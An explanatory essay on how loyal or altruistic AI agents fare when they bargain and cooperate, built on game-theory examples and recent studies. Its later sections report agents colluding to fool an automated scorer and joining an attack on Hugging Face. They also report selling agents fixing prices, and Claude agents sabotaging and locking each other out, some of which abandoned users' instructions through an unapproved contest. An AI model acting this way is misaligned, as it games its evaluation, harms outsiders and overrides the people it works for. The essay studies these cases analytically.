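A car that serves only its own passenger takes the motorway whatever the other car does. Two such cars give their passengers 3 each, for a total of 6, although 8 was possible. Sourbut and colleagues call this a cooperation problem, as distinct from a control problem, in which an agent fails to act on its own principal's preferences. They prove that even when agents are perfectly controlled, the only equilibrium can waste almost everything at stake.

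Concern for the other passenger solves the cooperation problem here. If both cars are on the motorway and one moves to the beach road, its own passenger loses 1 and the other passenger gains 3. A car therefore moves if its welfare weight is above one-third. The total rises to 8, but the passenger whose car gave way gets 2 instead of 3.

To measure how loyal an agent is, Sourbut and colleagues shift its payoffs and its principal's so that each set averages zero, then rescale both to the same length. They convert the distance between the two sets into a score, from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. In the route game, a car with a weight of 0.5 scores about 0.79, and one with a weight of 1 about 0.65. Yet if a coin toss decides which car gives way, two cars with weights of 0.5 give their passengers 4 each on average, while two perfectly loyal cars give theirs 3.

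This is consistent with the paper's main theorem, which sets an upper limit on what the principals can lose. The limit rises with disloyalty and falls with better cooperation, so a somewhat disloyal agent can still be good for the principals as a group. In the paper's simulations of small random games, the principals' welfare rose with both loyalty and competence, and loyalty mattered more.

If agents are perfectly loyal to their principals and cooperate perfectly with each other, the outcome is guaranteed only to be Pareto efficient for the principals. Suppose two agents can give their principals either (10, 0) or (0, 60), and they choose the option with the higher total score. If agent 1 counts ten points for each unit its principal receives and agent 2 counts one, the first option scores 100 and the second scores 60. The agents therefore choose the first option, which gives the principals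 a total of 10 instead of 60, even though each agent ranks the options exactly as its principal does.

### Why a principal might want a tougher agent

Sourbut and colleagues don't analyse how principals respond to each other's choice of agent, which economists study as strategic delegation. The route game shows why that choice matters. Suppose each passenger can pick a self-interested car or one with a welfare weight of 0.5, and two altruistic cars toss a coin to decide which gives way. A passenger's average payoff is then:

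| | Other car is self-interested | Other car is altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| **Own car is self-interested** | 3 | 6 |
| **Own car is altruistic** | 2 | 4 |

Each passenger does better with a self-interested car, whichever car the other picks. If both choose one, each gets a payoff of 3, although two altruistic cars would have given each of them 4. The passengers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in choosing their cars, even though the cars could have avoided one between themselves.

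This argument holds only if altruism increases the total. When two agents divide 100 units with full information, the Nash split is 50/50 whether both are self-interested or both give the other's welfare a weight of 0.25. A principal can still gain by sending a less altruistic agent, but the two principals together gain nothing from altruism.

Toughness can also leave a passenger worse off. Suppose congestion on the motorway reduces each car's payoff by 5 instead of 3, so two cars there get 1 each. A self-interested car now prefers the beach road if the other is on the motorway, while a spiteful car with a weight of −0.25 still always takes the motorway. The spiteful car gets its passenger 6 against a self-interested car, but only 1 against another spiteful car, where a self-interested car would get 2. If self-interested cars toss a coin for the motorway when they meet, a passenger does better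 with a self-interested car once more than two-thirds of the other cars are spiteful.

Some counterparts will deal only with an agent they trust. In Benjamin's model of exchange without a contract, a supplier won't start work if the buyer's agent is self-interested, but will if the agent is known to split gains equally. Even a principal who cares only about money should then choose the generous agent, provided the supplier can recognise it.

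A principal may also care about the other side, as one participant in Anthropic's Project Deal may have. In that case, an agent serves its principal loyally by being generous to the other side.

### When a developer chooses for everyone

A developer that supplies many agents faces a different choice from a single principal, because its agents often meet each other. Suppose a share q of the cars in the original route game use one developer's model and the rest are self-interested. If the developer makes its cars altruistic, its customers get 4 when they meet each other and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 + 2q. If it makes them self-interested, its customers always get 3. Its customers therefore do better on average with altruistic cars if the model runs more than half of all cars.

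When the other cars are altruistic, each customer would still gain by instructing their own car to be self-interested, getting 6 instead of 4. The developer has to prevent such instructions, or customers will undo its choice of altruistic cars one at a time.

Developers have begun to publish the values they want all copies of a model to share. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses the document in training. Anthropic lists Claude's principals as the company itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. The other party in a negotiation is normally not a principal. But when two Claude agents bargain, the same document has shaped both, so any concern for counterparts that it instils affects both sides. A principal is at risk mainly when its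 agent meets a counterpart that cares less about the other side.

### People as counterparts

People may treat an artificial agent more selfishly than they treat each other. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had laboratory participants divide 100 points with another person or with an agent based on a GPT model. The players took turns making offers, up to three in total. Each round of delay cut the first player's payoff to 60 per cent of its previous value and the second player's to 40 per cent. Purely self-interested players would agree at once on 84 points for the first player and 16 for the second.

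People offered more to other people than to the AI. In another version of the experiment, letting the AI's earnings go to another participant didn't significantly raise people's offers to the AI, but it made them more willing to accept its unfair offers, and the two sides agreed sooner. Fu and colleagues suggest that the first player's strong position left little room for generosity in opening offers, while a responder had to decide directly whether to deprive someone of money.

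For a principal, the results suggest that an agent should make clear whom it represents, at least when it makes the offers. They also suggest that an altruistic agent can't count on people to return its concern.

### Checking the other side's objective

An agent can guard against exploitation by valuing only counterparts that share its concern. Suppose altruistic cars in the route game can inspect other cars' objectives. Two altruistic cars toss a coin when they meet, but an altruistic car that meets a self-interested one takes the motorway. A passenger in a conditionally altruistic car then gets 4 against another such car and 3 against a self-interested one. A passenger in a self-interested car gets 3 against either type, so self-interest no longer gives an advantage.

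The check doesn't need to be perfect. Suppose it always recognises an altruist but mistakes an egoist for one with probability e, and the altruist then gives way. The egoist averages a payoff of 3 + 3e against the altruist. If everyone else has a conditional altruist, switching to an egoist gives a higher payoff only when e is above one-third. At an error rate of 10 per cent, conditional altruists do better than egoists if fewer than 87.5 per cent of the other cars are egoists.

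It is hard to know what an agent values. Sourbut and colleagues estimated their measures from samples of play in 100 random games and found loyalty much easier to estimate than competence. But they assumed that the observer could see the payoffs of both the agents and the principals. A counterpart usually sees only offers and replies, and the weight that language models appear to give others' welfare changes from task to task. Reading an agent's code or prompt helps only if the agent follows it. Better inspection also harms unconditional altruists, because it helps selfish counterparts find them.

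### Agents that copy instead of always cooperating

Conditional concern can also depend on what a counterpart does. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated this in groups of five. Each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by r and divides it equally among all five players, including those who gave nothing. When r is 3, a contribution of 1 adds 3 to the pool but returns only 0.6 to the contributor, so a self-interested player keeps its unit.

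Hintze and Adami simulated players over thousands of generations, and strategies that earned more spread through the population. They replaced some of each player's neighbours with AI agents and compared three policies for those agents.

When the agents always contributed, total cooperation rose with the number of agents, but the players became no more willing to contribute. Each unit a player contributes returns r/5 to that player however many others contribute, so more contributors raise the player's payoff without changing its choice. The result would differ in a game where the pool paid out only if at least three members contributed. With two agents always contributing, a single player could meet the threshold, and at an r of 3 that player would contribute 1 unit and get back 1.8.

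When each player controlled the agents around it, the players evolved to keep their own money and make the agents contribute, because each agent paid for its own contribution. At r = 3, a player gained 0.6 from every agent it made contribute but lost 0.4 by contributing itself. Real users might face a different choice, because a principal normally pays for what its agent gives away.

Only the policy of copying changed the players' behaviour. Each agent contributed exactly as often as the player at the centre of its group. If a fraction ρ of that player's k neighbours copy it, its own contribution brings ρk others with it, and contributing pays when

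r ≥ (k + 1)/(1 + ρk)

With four neighbours, the threshold falls quickly:

| Share of neighbours that copy | Lowest r at which contributing pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 |
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.67 |
| 75% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 |

The same formula applies to an altruist whose neighbours don't copy it. A player with a welfare weight of w on each neighbour counts r/5 for itself and w times r/5 for each of the four others, so it contributes when r is at least 5/(1 + 4w). An egoist therefore makes the same choice as an altruist whose welfare weight equals the share of the egoist's neighbours that copy it. If half of them do, the egoist behaves as if it had a weight of 0.5.

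The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* lists limits the researchers acknowledge. Their agents observe and copy players perfectly, the groups have no network structure, and real people respond to norms and emotions as well as payoffs. The model also gives each group one central player for the agents to copy. In a real group with several people, an agent would have to decide whose behaviour to follow, and each person would have less influence over it.

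### Limits on concessions

A principal can also limit how much the agent may give away without changing how much it cares about its counterpart. As in the ultimatum game, a minimum acceptable share protects an altruist if the other side knows about it. When the agents divide 100 units, a minimum of 40 doesn't change the outcome against an equally altruistic counterpart, because they would agree on 50/50 anyway.

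A fixed minimum can block good deals. If the counterpart could get 70 elsewhere, it won't accept less than 70, so if the agent must get 40, there is no deal and the two sides lose a surplus of 30. A minimum of 40 per cent of the surplus would lower the agent's minimum to 12 and allow a deal. But then the counterpart has a reason to exaggerate its alternative. If it claims it could get 80 elsewhere and the agent believes it, the agent's minimum falls to 8.

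### Concern for some and not for others

So far, each agent has valued the welfare of the party it is bargaining with. If agents instead value the welfare of their own group, helping its members may harm people outside it.

Suppose two sellers with no costs each choose how much to sell, and the price is 100 minus the total quantity. The outcome depends on whose welfare they value:

| Each seller gives a weight of 0.5 to | Price | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' gain |
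|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 33.3 | 2,222 | 2,222 |
| the other seller | 42.9 | 2,449 | 1,633 |
| the other seller and the buyers | 20.0 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

When each seller gives its rival's welfare a weight of 0.5 and the buyers' welfare none, both restrict their sales because extra sales lower the rival's price. Together the sellers earn 227 more, but the buyers lose 589, so the market is worse off overall. If the sellers also give the buyers' welfare a weight of 0.5, they sell more than egoists would, and the market is better off.

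*On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (Lombardi and Tonin, 2018) shows that trade can stop altogether when traders care about the welfare of others on their own side of the market. In the model, a few traders own good x and a few own good y. Each trader offers some of what it owns, and the traders on each side divide everything the other side offers in proportion to their own offers.

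If traders care only about themselves and the opposite side, an equilibrium with trade provably exists under standard assumptions, including large enough gains from trade. A larger offer gives the opposite side more, so caring about that side strengthens the reason to trade. But a larger offer also leaves less of good y for other traders on the offerer's own side.

In the counterexample, two sellers own 4 units of x each. Both value a unit of x at 2/3, but seller 1 values a unit of y at 1 and seller 2 values it at 2. Seller 1 gives seller 2's welfare a weight of 0.5. If seller 1 increases its offer and receives one more unit of y that would have gone to seller 2, it gains 1, but seller 2's loss of 2 counts as a loss of 1 for seller 1 and cancels the gain. Seller 1 has also given up some x, so it prefers to offer nothing.

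Seller 2 is then the only trader supplying x and gets all of the y on offer however little x it supplies. It can always do better by supplying less, so no positive offer is optimal and the only equilibrium has no trade. Altruism has harmed both the buyers and seller 2, the trader it was meant to help. If seller 2 could exchange 0.25 units of x for 0.25 units of y, it would gain about 0.33 and a buyer would gain 0.25.

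The counterexample shows that same-side altruism can destroy trade, but not that this is common. It relies on a small market and on seller 2 valuing y twice as much as seller 1 does. Lombardi and Tonin cite earlier work in which concern for others doesn't change the outcome when markets are perfectly competitive. Spite towards the opposite side can also end trade, because each offer helps the people the trader wants to harm.

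Sellers can coordinate on high prices out of self-interest, so high prices alone don't show that they care about each other. In experiments described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight selling agents each tried to maximise their own profit. Given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. This coordination raised the prices buyers paid.

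### Agents that gave up their own prospects

In the clearest recent case of agents apparently making sacrifices for their peers, the agents also harmed an outsider. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the July 2026 incident at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant a large number of agents to work separately on a security test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had impossible tasks, and they looked together for a way to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

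Some agents risked their own chance of passing by running experiments to get information for the others. In their written reasoning, they cited helping peers, having little chance of success anyway, and obeying the group. Other agents had also pressured some of them. One agent prepared a risky experiment but removed it shortly before submitting its work because it judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit.

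These sacrifices may have required very little altruism. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing and gives it up for an experiment that raises 200 other agents' chances by one percentage point each. It gives up 0.02 expected passes and the others gain 2, so it needs to give their welfare a weight of only slightly more than 0.01 relative to its own. An agent that believes it has already failed gives up nothing. Sacrifices by agents with plenty of time left are stronger evidence of altruism, and METR found at least one such agent that hesitated because it still had time, before other agents persuaded it.

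Helping others was also a minority motive for the attack itself. AI tools classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found an interest in the scorer in 97 and a wish to help peers or the group in 21. Some agents expressed both. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Tel Aviv University sociology researcher Or Rubin offers three other hypotheses. Training to be agreeable may make agents give in to repeated requests, human writing may have taught them patterns of solidarity and self-sacrifice, or training in groups may have rewarded them for shared success. Critics of an earlier study of apparent loyalty between agents also suggested that models might be imitating human social behaviour, according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026).

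Agreeableness better explains why some agents gave in under pressure than why others shared discoveries nobody had asked for. Training in groups could explain both behaviors. One researcher noted that OpenAI's agents had learned to collaborate in certain training settings, but METR did not investigate what role training played.

Broad concern for others' welfare fits the evidence poorly. An agent that valued everyone affected would have taken the harm to Hugging Face into account. METR found that agents often recognised they were going beyond their task and sometimes expressed ethical doubts, but these doubts very rarely stopped them. If the agents did value others, they seem to have valued mainly other agents.

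### Agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's study also tested agents whose users wanted different things. Three copies of the same Claude model shared one program, and each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew about the others at the start. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model it tested.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another. Some episodes ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce, in which all three agreed on a way to stop. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 per cent of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

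The truces don't show that Mythos 5 placed a high weight on its counterparts' objectives. In some episodes, an agent first won by force and later reversed its actions. An agent might also stop fighting because it realised the others were following their own instructions, or because endless conflict would leave its own user with nothing. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at cooperating, and that they can take forceful action faster.

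Agents can also reach a truce by giving up a principal's interests. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent assigned Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. After Rust won, the other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

At most one of the three users could have had the language they wanted, and the agents decided which one through a contest that none of the users had approved. In many other truces, the agents undid their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in, which left the choice of language to the people it affected.
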